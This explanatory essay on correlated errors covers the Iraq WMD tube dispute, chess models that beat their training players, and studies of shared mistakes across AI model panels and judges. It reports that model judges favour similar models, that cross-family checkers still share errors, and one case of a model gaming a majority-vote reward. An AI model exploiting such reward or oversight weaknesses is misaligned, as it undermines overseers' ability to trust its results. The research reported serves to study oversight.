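The nuclear claim depended mainly on aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in a thin-walled tube called a rotor. In April 2001 the CIA wrote that the tubes had little use except in uranium enrichment. The Energy Department, which employed the government's main centrifuge experts, disagreed the next day. The tubes were half as wide as the rotors in a centrifuge that Iraq had tested in 1990, and Iraq did not seem to be buying the other parts it would need.

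By May 2001 the Energy Department had found a better explanation for the tubes, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Iraq had used similar tubes in artillery rockets for years and had about 66,000 in stock in 1996. In August the department published a detailed comparison showing that the new tubes had the same alloy, diameter and length as the old ones. The new tubes' walls were 3.3 millimetres thick, more than three times the thickness of known aluminium centrifuge rotors. Iraq could have modified the tubes for centrifuges, but the department considered this unlikely.

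The CIA had some arguments for its view. Older designs with aluminium rotors were the only centrifuges Iraq had built without much foreign help, so it might have returned to one of them even if better designs existed. Iraq had tried to hide its purchases and had asked for unusually precise manufacturing. But it routinely hid purchases of harmless goods too, because sanctions made buying them openly slow and uncertain. An inexperienced engineer copying a foreign rocket might also demand more precision than necessary.

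Other agencies then appeared to confirm the CIA's view. The CIA compared the tubes with a centrifuge from the 1950s, whose walls it said were 2.8 millimetres thick. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) found this presentation "very compelling" and repeated the figure in its own paper. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that all the walls in the designs by the centrifuge's inventor were less than 1 millimetre thick. The two agencies therefore agreed on the figure because the DIA had repeated the CIA's mistake.

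The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center provided a more persuasive confirmation. Its conventional-weapons specialists judged that the tubes were poor choices for rockets, partly because the walls were too thick. This made the CIA more confident, since the experts on rockets seemed to have ruled out that use. But the WMD Commission found that the center's two main rocket analysts hadn't known the dimensions of Iraq's existing rockets, which matched those of the new tubes exactly. The Energy Department had published these dimensions a year earlier.

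The CIA also passed up chances to find its mistake. In early September 2002 it rejected an officer's suggestion to obtain the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. It tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department. One of its analysts told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. Iraq would probably have said this whether or not it was true, so its answer was weak evidence for rockets and no evidence for centrifuges.

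### A majority with conflicting reasons

Six agencies took a position on the tubes when they discussed the estimate. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for centrifuges, and the agencies responsible for intercepted communications and satellite images agreed. The Department of Energy (DOE) and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were for rockets. The estimate included these dissents at some length, but its main judgement followed the majority. A senior intelligence official complained to the WMD Commission that in this process the "FBI has the same vote as the DOE", even when one agency knows far more about the subject.

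The Energy Department nevertheless agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on other evidence, such as attempts to buy magnets and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA did not think this other evidence was enough without the tubes, so there were three positions:

| | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough? | Was Iraq rebuilding its programme? |
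|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy Department | No | Yes | Yes |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | No | No | No |

If each of these positions had one vote, each reason would lose two to one, but the conclusion would win two to one. Political theorists call this pattern the discursive dilemma. A reader who learned only that most agencies believed Iraq was rebuilding its programme would not know that the CIA and the Energy Department each rejected the other's main reason.

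The Energy Department had weak reasons for agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The reports about African uranium came from forged documents, one of which described a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", a date that fell on a Friday. A department analyst told the WMD Commission that, before the war, the department had not wanted to say Iraq wasn't rebuilding the programme. The analyst denied that there had been political pressure, and the commission found no evidence that such pressure had changed anyone's judgement. Still, the analyst's admission suggests that the department did not agree because of the evidence alone.

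The dissents received even less attention in public. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, officials who cited the tubes as evidence before the war played down the contrary opinions of the Energy and State Departments.

### Why experts give similar answers

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, explain in general terms why experts' judgements resemble each other. They assume that judges form opinions by weighing cues, pieces of evidence such as a tube's price or wall thickness. The correlation between two judges then depends on five things. Two describe the evidence: the number of cues and how strongly the cues correlate with one another. The other three describe the judges: how much they differentiate between cues, what weights they give them, and how reliably they apply those weights.

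A simple case shows how these factors interact. Suppose two judges each average m cues, no cue is available to both, and any two cues have the correlation c. The covariance of the two averages is c, and the variance of each average is (1+(m−1)c)/m times that of a single cue. Dividing the first by the second gives the correlation between the judges:

m·c / (1+(m−1)c)

If the correlation between cues, c, is 0.5, two judges who each use one cue also have a correlation of 0.5. This rises to 0.83 with five cues each and 0.95 with twenty. The judges become more alike as they study more evidence, even though they never look at the same item, because averaging removes what is peculiar to each cue and leaves what the cues share. If the cues are uncorrelated, so are the judges, however many cues they use. This helps explain why Broomell and Budescu found that the correlation between cues plays a central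 role.

Random inconsistency makes judges agree less without making them more accurate. If it accounts for a fifth of the variance in each judge's opinions, the correlation between them falls from 0.83 to 0.67. The model describes how similar their judgements are and does not measure how similar their errors are.

Experts with the same training are likely to look at the same cues and give them similar weights. In this simple model, two consistent judges who do so will always agree, even if the cues are unrelated. Judges with different training can disagree, but only if the cues support different conclusions. Almost all the evidence on the mobile factories came from Curveball, so analysts with other backgrounds would have made little difference unless they distrusted him. The evidence on the tubes was mixed. Iraq's secrecy seemed to suggest centrifuges, while the dimensions suggested rockets,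 and the Energy Department's engineers knew how much weight to give the dimensions.

Broomell and Budescu tested their model's predictions with empirical data. They also showed that adding judges typically improves a group's performance faster than adding cues, but this may not hold when almost all the evidence comes from one person. Another analyst reading Curveball's reports could have added very little, whereas the CIA's interview with him exposed the fabrication.

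### Expert panels with known answers

In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) measured how similar experts' errors are under more ordinary conditions. The study used 40 panels in which 698 experts estimated 586 quantities from their own fields, such as volcanology, whose true values were or became known. For each quantity, the experts gave a middle estimate and a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

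Cooke recorded the percentile at which the true value fell in each expert's distribution. An expert who had thought there was an 80% chance of a lower value, for example, would be recorded at the 80th percentile. The average correlation between these percentiles for experts on the same panel was 0.39. Kohli's figure for a panel of AI models is also 0.39, but the two calculations are too different to compare closely. Experts were much less similar in which of their ranges missed the true value, so they tended to err in the same direction without being overconfident about the same questions.

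Agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. When experts' middle estimates more often fell on the same side of the truth, their ranges tended to be less accurate, but the average of their middle estimates tended to have a smaller error. Cooke also counted how often experts' ranges contained or missed the truth together. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues by this measure were the more accurate ones on panels that were accurate overall, but the less accurate ones on inaccurate panels. Someone who doesn't know whether a panel is good therefore can't use this kind of agreement to pick its best members. Both measures of agreement require the true values, so they differ from the agreement that readers of the Iraq estimate could see.

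The choice of experts and the method of combining them mattered much more. When Cooke averaged the middle estimates on each panel, the mean error was about 23,000 times the true value, because a few guesses were wrong by enormous factors. Using only the expert on each panel with the most accurate probabilities reduced this to 6.3 times. That comparison is too favourable, because Cooke selected and scored the experts on the same questions. But earlier research that Cooke cites found that, on new questions, weighting experts by their past performance worked better than weighting them equally. Cooke recommends looking for "better experts not bigger crowds".

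### Catching an error and acting on it

The Iraq estimate is a biased sample of one. Two inquiries studied it in detail because it was wrong and had grave consequences, while a false claim that another agency corrects in time rarely becomes famous. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often teams of specialists fail, or whether they fail more often than a single analyst. It does show that separate organisations are not necessarily independent. The analysts shared sources, read each other's conclusions and remembered that they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence attributed much of the failure to groupthink, the pressure to conform to a group's apparent consensus, but shared evidence could have produced much of the same agreement without that pressure.

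Some of the error was also hard to avoid. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, and even its own generals were surprised when Saddam Hussein told them in late 2002 that he had no weapons of mass destruction. The WMD Commission did not expect analysts to have discovered that he had none, but it thought they should have been less wrong and more candid about how little they knew.

The dispute over the tubes shows that a team can get the answer wrong even when one of its members finds the error. The chance that a team corrects a mistake is the chance that somebody detects it multiplied by the chance that the others act on the objection. If specialists detect 80% of errors but the others act on only half of their objections, the team corrects 40%. Even perfect detection would raise this only to 50%. Recruiting people with more varied knowledge helps a team detect errors, but it may not make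 the team more likely to act on objections, because fewer colleagues will understand them.

Giving the relevant experts the final say would have helped on centrifuges, where the Energy Department was right, but hurt on rockets, where the Army's centre was the official authority and was wrong. A comparison of the new tubes with the ones Iraq already had was more informative than the centre's credentials.

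United Nations inspectors made this comparison after they returned to Iraq in late 2002. It was an external check, meaning a test whose result does not depend on the judgement being tested. They also examined the records behind Iraq's demands for greater precision and found that an engineer had been trying to improve the rockets without redesigning them. On 7 March 2003 their director reported that there was no evidence the tubes were for anything other than rockets. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA rejected the inspectors' conclusions and suggested that Iraq was fooling them. The invasion began less than two weeks after the director's report.

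## A chess model that outplays the players it imitates

The agencies behind the Iraq estimate could at least record a dissent. A single AI model has no separate members to dissent, but it learns from many people, so its answers may contain some of the benefit of a crowd. Chess is convenient for studying this because ratings measure the skill of both people and programs.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on chess games from the website Lichess. Each model, called ChessFormer, was trained only on games by players rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500. It learned to predict the next character in game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". It was given no board positions, rules or player ratings, and no reward for good moves.

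Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, set to three levels. The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, roughly that of an average Lichess player. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence, meaning that a model does better than the best of the experts whose data it learned from. The model with a cap of 1500 did not transcend. The largest gain was for the model with a cap of 1000, which finished about 500 points above its cap. Under the usual rating formula, a player with that advantage wins about 95% of the available points.

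### How low temperature works as a vote

The two successful models beat their sources only at a low temperature, which makes a model favour its most likely answer more strongly. At temperature T, the program changes each move's probability from p to p^(1/T), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If three moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the model plays them that often at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, it plays the first move 66% of the time, and at 0.1, 99.4% of the time. At 0.001, the lowest temperature in the experiment, it practically always plays the first move.

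A perfect imitator of k players who contribute equally would give each move the average of the probabilities with which the players choose it. If R1 to Rk are the players' average results, the imitator's result at a temperature of 1 is

(R1 + R2 + … + Rk) / k

An average cannot exceed its largest member, so this model cannot beat the best player. But at a temperature near zero, it plays the most common move in the mixture, as if the players had voted. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best player at a sufficiently low temperature if and only if always choosing the most common move does.

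If every move is either right or wrong, the low-temperature model is right whenever the right move is the most common one among the players it imitates. If that happens in 80% of positions and the best player is right in 70%, the model outplays the best player. As in open-ended diagnosis, the right move needs only more votes than any single wrong move, not a majority.

ChessFormer only approximates this vote because it writes moves one character at a time. If 40% of players move a bishop to one particular square and 60% move a knight to various squares, the model will start by writing N for knight, even if the bishop move is the most common single move.

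### Two positions

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla often reach a position where they must save their queen. Each finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a characteristic mistake:

| | Save the queen | Take a pawn | Give check | Trade bishops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Ben | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Carla | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Mixture | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

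At a temperature of 1, a model trained on the players' games saves the queen 40% of the time, as they do. At a low temperature, it always saves the queen. This is better than polling the players for their favourite moves, which would produce three different mistakes, because the model's predictions also reflect the moves they play less often.

In another position, Anna and Ben share the habit of grabbing a pawn that they should leave alone:

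| | Save the queen | Take the pawn |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 80% |
| Ben | 30% | 70% |
| Carla | 90% | 10% |
| Mixture | 47% | 53% |

Here the low-temperature model always takes the pawn. It makes this mistake more often than Anna, who avoids it a fifth of the time, and Carla's skill has no effect on its choice. Lowering the temperature has reduced the model's accuracy from 47% to zero in this position. Whether the model outplays the players it imitates overall depends on how often each kind of position comes up and how serious the mistakes are.

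A model can outplay the player it imitates even if it learns from only one person. Suppose a player finds the best of 20 legal moves half the time and otherwise picks a move at random. That player chooses the best move 52.5% of the time and each other move 2.5% of the time, so a low-temperature imitator always plays the best one. Zhang and colleagues prove this for any expert whose mistakes are uniformly random. We therefore can't tell from ChessFormer's rating how much of the gain came from combining different people and how much from removing each person's own inconsistency.

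The gain was concentrated in a few positions. In games by the model with a cap of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per move, but by more than five points in some positions. We would expect this if the vote mostly prevents occasional blunders.

### Diverse data and shared mistakes

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. To test this, they measured the entropy of players' moves in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of games. Entropy is high when players choose many different moves and zero when they all choose the same one. Average entropy fell as the rating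 cap rose, as they had predicted.

This is suggestive, but there were only three models, and a small network that plays from text alone might not get far beyond 1500 whatever data it was trained on. Entropy also doesn't show whether the right move is the most common. If the 40% move in the first table were a mistake and one of the 20% moves were right, the entropy would be the same, but the vote would pick the mistake.

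Separate evidence suggests that chess players' mistakes cluster in particular positions. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studied endgames with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play. It found that the position predicted mistakes better than the player's skill did. A 20-percentage-point increase in the share of legal moves that were mistakes affected the error rate more than a 600-point difference in rating. In several common positions, stronger players made mistakes more often than weaker ones, so a model might not avoid those mistakes by learning only from better players.

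*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes a network that predicts whether more than 10% of players will blunder in a given position. It was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This confirms that many errors are predictable from the position, though it does not show that most players choose the same wrong move.

Maia, an earlier set of models from the same research, plays the move a human would most likely choose. The version trained on players rated about 1100 had a Lichess blitz rating of 1487, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). This may be another case of transcendence, but Maia's developers excluded moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock, which probably removed many rushed mistakes before any averaging.

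### Three ways to outperform the sources

Voting is only one way in which a model can exceed its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three, each of which has a counterpart in a human team:

| | What a team would do | What a model needs from its sources |
|---|---|---|
| Removing noise | Vote | Different mistakes on the same question |
| Selecting an expert | Refer the question to whoever knows most | More text from those who are right about a subject than from those who are wrong |
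| Combining knowledge | Reason together | Correct pieces of the answer, and examples of how to join such pieces |

To test these, they invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by 54,500 facts. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about it, and language models learned from the paragraphs. In the test of noise removal, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. On a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, the model was only about as accurate as one expert.

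Selecting an expert works even without a low temperature. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 95% of the time and about cryptography 50% of the time, and a cryptographer has the opposite strengths. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates the mixture is right 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5% of the time on both subjects. Either person alone would average 72.5% across the two. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that such a gain requires

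average of (ra − rb) × (ga − gb) > 0

where ra and rb measure how good each expert's answers to a question are, and ga and gb are the shares of the text on that question that each wrote. In other words, people must tend to write more about what they know better.

In the experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but models were nearly perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and the experts mostly wrote about what they knew. Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy when non-experts share a misconception. However, they seem to have generated each expert's errors separately, so the experiment does not show how well selection works against one popular myth. If 100 people each repeat a myth once and ten experts each correct it five times, the myth still appears twice as often as the correction.

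A model might overcome this by learning which sources to trust. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) found that, in a set of news articles, two statements from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. One false statement is therefore evidence against others in the same document, and a model that learns this pattern can do more than count how many sources make each claim.

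Combining knowledge is the hardest of the three. One expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider heads the government there. Neither alone can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. Models answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Varied phrasing in the training text raised this to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. The experts in this test made no errors, but in practice uncertainty about each piece would accumulate, as it did in the layered inferences about Iraq's chemical weapons.

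A team of specialists could use all three methods. A vote helps little if only one member understands the question, so the team would do better to refer the question to that member, as the agencies could have done with the Energy Department on centrifuges. Combining knowledge would be most useful for problems like the interaction between Paxlovid and verapamil, where each doctor may know half of what matters.

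### The errors that averaging leaves

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compared the effects of random and consistent errors. Small models were trained on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training data, the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in the other, they followed the same false rule for each type of problem. The largest model in this comparison solved 53% of test problems after training with random errors and 36% after training with consistent ones.

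Random errors split the votes among different wrong answers, so the right answer can come first with no more support than before, whereas a consistent error concentrates the votes on one wrong answer. When false solutions followed a single rule and outnumbered correct ones by four to one, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of comparisons. For one consistent rule, which changed only the first multiplication in each problem, the model did shift somewhat toward the correct solution, and Krestnikov could not explain why.

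Training on many people can thus produce a single model that removes their scattered errors but keeps their common ones. Asking the model again may not expose the errors that remain. In the second chess position, repeated answers at a temperature of 1 would vary, which might alert someone to the problem, but a vote over enough of them would almost certainly choose the pawn. The other three players would also outvote Carla, but she could show them how they were about to lose the queen.

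Choosing the most frequent answer may discard a correct one. *TRUER* (2026) reports that when language models made 32 attempts at a mathematics problem and the most frequent answer was wrong, at least one attempt was often correct.

### Training on results

This account describes imitation, but developers now often train models further by rewarding correct results. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the standard version, in which an answer earns 1 point if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Whether the model keeps a mistake then no longer depends on how many people made it. In the second chess position, saving the queen would lead to better results than taking the pawn, so training would make the model more likely to save the queen, even though most of the players preferred to take the pawn.

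A model has to try a move before it can learn that the move works. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) took a much stronger chess network, trained to imitate a program's search rather than human games, and trained it further through self-play. Before this training, it chose a wrong move in 6,840 puzzle positions, though in 71% of them the right move was its second choice. Afterwards it solved 1,595 of these positions, but none of the 390 in which it had originally given the right move less than a 5% chance. The training was short, and longer training might have solved some of those too. Still, rewards seem to correct a common mistake most easily when a sizeable minority of the sources avoided it.

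The reward also has to come from an external check, such as the result of a game. In one experiment from *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a language model earned rewards for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to math problems. It ended up answering "1" to almost everything, and its accuracy fell from 44% to 2.4% while its reward kept rising.

Such training sometimes works. Wilson (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that in five models, majority-vote rewards changed the model in nearly the same direction as rewards for correct answers. The votes were often wrong, but the errors on different questions pushed the model in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out. Rewards for correct answers still gave better final results. The distinction between scattered and shared errors therefore matters here too, but the errors must be scattered across questions rather than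 people.

Rewarding correct results can also make a model's answers less varied. Without a measure to preserve variety, the chess network of Miłosz and colleagues put 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence of opening moves. A model trained this way may make fewer mistakes than its sources, but repeated sampling could be even less likely to reveal those that remain.

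## Panels made of different AI models

A model from another company might catch the mistakes that remain after averaging, since a different team collected its data and trained it. This works only if models from different companies usually err on different questions, or at least give different wrong answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions. On average, pairs of models matched 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. Models that picked at random among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Chance matches are more common on Helm because its questions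 have four options, while most of Hugging Face's have ten. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), a study of three models that answer questions about images, found matches in 64% to 74% of joint errors.

Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People who don't know the capital of Illinois, for example, may be drawn to Chicago. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much of the overlap is peculiar to AI, but they do show how often comparing two models would fail to reveal an error. Gorbett and colleagues cite totals from the same data: an average pair gave the same wrong answer on about 18% of all Hugging Face questions and 9% of all Helm questions.

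Models from the same company made matching errors more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. On Helm, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to the rate of matching errors, while raising both models' accuracy from average to one standard deviation above average added about 13. On Hugging Face, the company mattered slightly more than accuracy. Choosing models from different companies also doesn't guarantee different errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between the two models.

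### Adjusting for accuracy

Overall agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because models that are usually right must usually agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that we would expect from independent models. If two models have accuracies a1 and a2 and each question has m options, then

chance agreement = a1·a2 + (1−a1)(1−a2)/(m−1)

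Here a1·a2 is the chance that both are right, and the rest is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. Their measure, CAPA, is the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models agree on 80% of four-option questions. If each is right 80% of the time, chance agreement is 65% and CAPA is 0.42. If each is right 90% of the time, chance agreement is 81% and CAPA is -0.07. Models this accurate can agree on as few as 80% of questions only if they never get the same question wrong. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives each option, so two models that favor opposite options by 51% to 49% count as agreeing about half the time.

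Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rose as models became more capable. They also had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A judge that gets a fact wrong will mark the same error as correct in another model's answer.

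CAPA doesn't show why two models resemble each other. Its chance term treats all questions as equally hard, so questions that are hard for all models also raise the score. A positive value therefore doesn't prove that two models learned the same falsehood, but it still counts against using one to check the other.

### Nine judges and a hundred people

Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was worth about 2.2 independent votes. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On three other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

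The judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. On another 22 pairs, all nine judges were wrong but split between the two wrong answers, so comparing their verdicts would at least have shown a disagreement.

Using judges from different companies made little difference. The average error correlation was 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for those from different ones. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.9 votes, less than the full panel, because the better judges tended to fail on the same hard questions. Asking all nine judges to reason step by step before answering also reduced the panel to 1.9 votes.

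Kohli reports that human panels do much better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on three sets of questions where the models had 2.2 to 2.5. This comparison is weak because Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten answers at random from the 100 people had given to each question, so no real group of ten people judged the whole set. Having ten people rather than nine models also slightly favors the human panels, but correcting for this would lower their figures by at most about 0.3.

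The more serious problem is that the majority of the same 100 people defined the correct answer. When most people make the same mistake, that mistake is treated as the correct answer, and only the minority who avoided it are marked wrong. Suppose a tenth of a set of yes-or-no questions are misleading, and 80% of people get each of those wrong but only 10% get each of the others wrong. The error correlation between two people is then 0.31, and ten people count as 2.6 independent votes. With the majority's answer as the key, only 20% of people seem to be wrong on each misleading question. The measured correlation drops to 0.01, and the ten people seem to count as 9.2 independent votes.

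The models get no such help, because the answer key wasn't adjusted to fit their majority. A model loses a point when it avoids a common human mistake. We therefore can't conclude that people are more independent than models. The low figure for the models is better supported. On the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes, and on a test with fixed correct answers it was worth 2.0.

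### When every model is wrong

A panel may contain the right answer even if most of its members are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that the accuracy of any method that selects one member's answer can be at most 1 minus the all-wrong rate, the share of questions on which every member is wrong. This limit applies to a vote and to a router, a program that sends each question to whichever model seems best suited to it.

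The correlations between pairs of models don't determine the all-wrong rate. Chen proves this with a case that we can write out for three models, A, B and C, and four equally common types of question:

| Type of question | Who is wrong in panel 1 | Who is wrong in panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | C |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | A |

In both panels, each model is wrong half the time, any two models are both wrong a quarter of the time, and the errors of any two models have zero correlation. Yet the all-wrong rate is 0 in panel 1 and 25% in panel 2. A low all-wrong rate also doesn't guarantee an accurate majority vote. On yes-or-no questions, the majority is right 25% of the time in panel 1 and 75% in panel 2. Panel 1 is better only for someone who can recognise the right answer when a single member gives it, for example by running code or checking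 a proof.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Of the 330 problems that all the models answered, they all got 17 wrong, or 5.2%, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Standard statistical models fitted to the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted only about 2%. Chen concludes that there are some problems all the models fail on together, which pairwise correlations can't capture.

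The best model solved 83.6% of these problems, and 94.8% were solved by at least one model, so a perfect router would have gained 11 percentage points. Chen instead trained a router for 15 models on an easier mix of questions, where a perfect router would have gained about 4 points. The trained router scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for the best model alone, a difference that could be due to chance. When Chen gave GPT-5 mini a description of each model's strengths and asked it to choose, it picked the best overall model every time. Across all 455 possible groups of three models, majority voting was on average 2 points less accurate than the group's best member, and 10 points less accurate on a harder set.

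*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 305 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 15 models, scored 90.5%, while a majority vote among all 15 scored 84.3%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the researchers interpret this to mean that the group collectively has the answer. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so this figure is little evidence of legal knowledge.

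Guessing also complicates Chen's results. For each of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. Chen then removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers. All 18 were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results. With fewer models, it was more likely that all would fail, and the grading was less certain because five language models did it. The number of questions that all 18 missed ranged from 3 to 19, depending on how many graders had to accept an answer. Still, correct guesses on a multiple-choice test can hide the fact that no model knows the answer to a question.

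### Errors in the answer key

Some errors that all the models seem to share are really mistakes by the people who wrote the questions. If the answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the models seem to have failed together. Of the five Colombian questions that all 15 models missed, one required a document that the models did not have, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a contested legal doctrine. The keyed answers to the other two amounted to "both" and "none", which models tend to overlook.

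Even leading researchers can write ambiguous questions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. The researchers discovered only after the final runs that two problems allowed more than one answer because they left a convention unspecified.

An audit in *From Small to Large* (2026) suggests that problems with answer keys can account for much of the all-wrong rate. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the keys to 107 medical questions that twelve models had all missed. These were mixed with other questions, and the reviewer did not see the models' answers. A second reviewer then tried to defend each key that Claude rejected. The two rejected 65 of the 107 keys, but none of the 60 for questions that all twelve models had solved. They judged 18 of the rejected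 keys wrong, one outdated, and the other 46 questions ambiguous or open to another equally good answer.

The audit used AI models as reviewers, and they might have rejected a correct key because they shared the twelve models' mistake. Unanimous disagreement with a key is therefore hard to interpret without a human expert or some other external check. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that 81% of the questions it flagged from patterns in models' answers were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others, so these patterns are at least useful for choosing which keys to examine. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts regraded the answers and separated the models' errors from those of the grader and the benchmark.

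If the medical proportions applied to Chen's 17 mathematics problems, removing those with wrong or outdated answer keys would reduce the all-wrong rate from 5.2% to about 4.2%. Removing every doubtful question would reduce it to about 2%, the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations. This is only an illustration, because mathematics keys are probably more reliable than medical ones. But Chen reports no check of the 17 problems, and 83.6% is a suspiciously low score for the best of 67 recent models on problems written for school students. The evidence from programming is more reliable, because Chen kept only problems whose accepted solution passed the tests. All 18 models that attempted these problems failed on 5 of the 63.

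Wrong answer keys could also help explain why better models seem to make more similar mistakes. Suppose 2% of the keys are wrong and two models otherwise err independently. If each errs on 40% of questions, the wrong keys account for about 11% of the cases in which both seem to be wrong. If each errs on only 5%, they account for 89%. But wrong keys can't be the whole explanation, because Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.28 between models on simple, carefully curated statements with almost no labelling mistakes.

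### A checker from another family

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether it is safer to check a model with one from a different family, using 15 open-weight models (models whose internal workings anyone can inspect) from five families. They mainly used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to tell true claims from false ones.

With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A lower correlation helped so little because about half of the shared errors came from the p1·p2 term in the formula for two judges. This term is the product of the two error rates, and it doesn't shrink when the checker comes from another family.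 The rate of shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so testing a particular pair is much more informative than knowing who built the models.

Two other studies also found that model family was a poor guide to how similar models' answers or errors were. In the Colombian data, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini's than to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), Google's Gemma and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. Replacing the large Qwen judge's verdicts with those of another arrangement improved the results by 10 points when the errors were least alike and by 3 when they were most alike. There were only six arrangements, so this pattern is suggestive at best.

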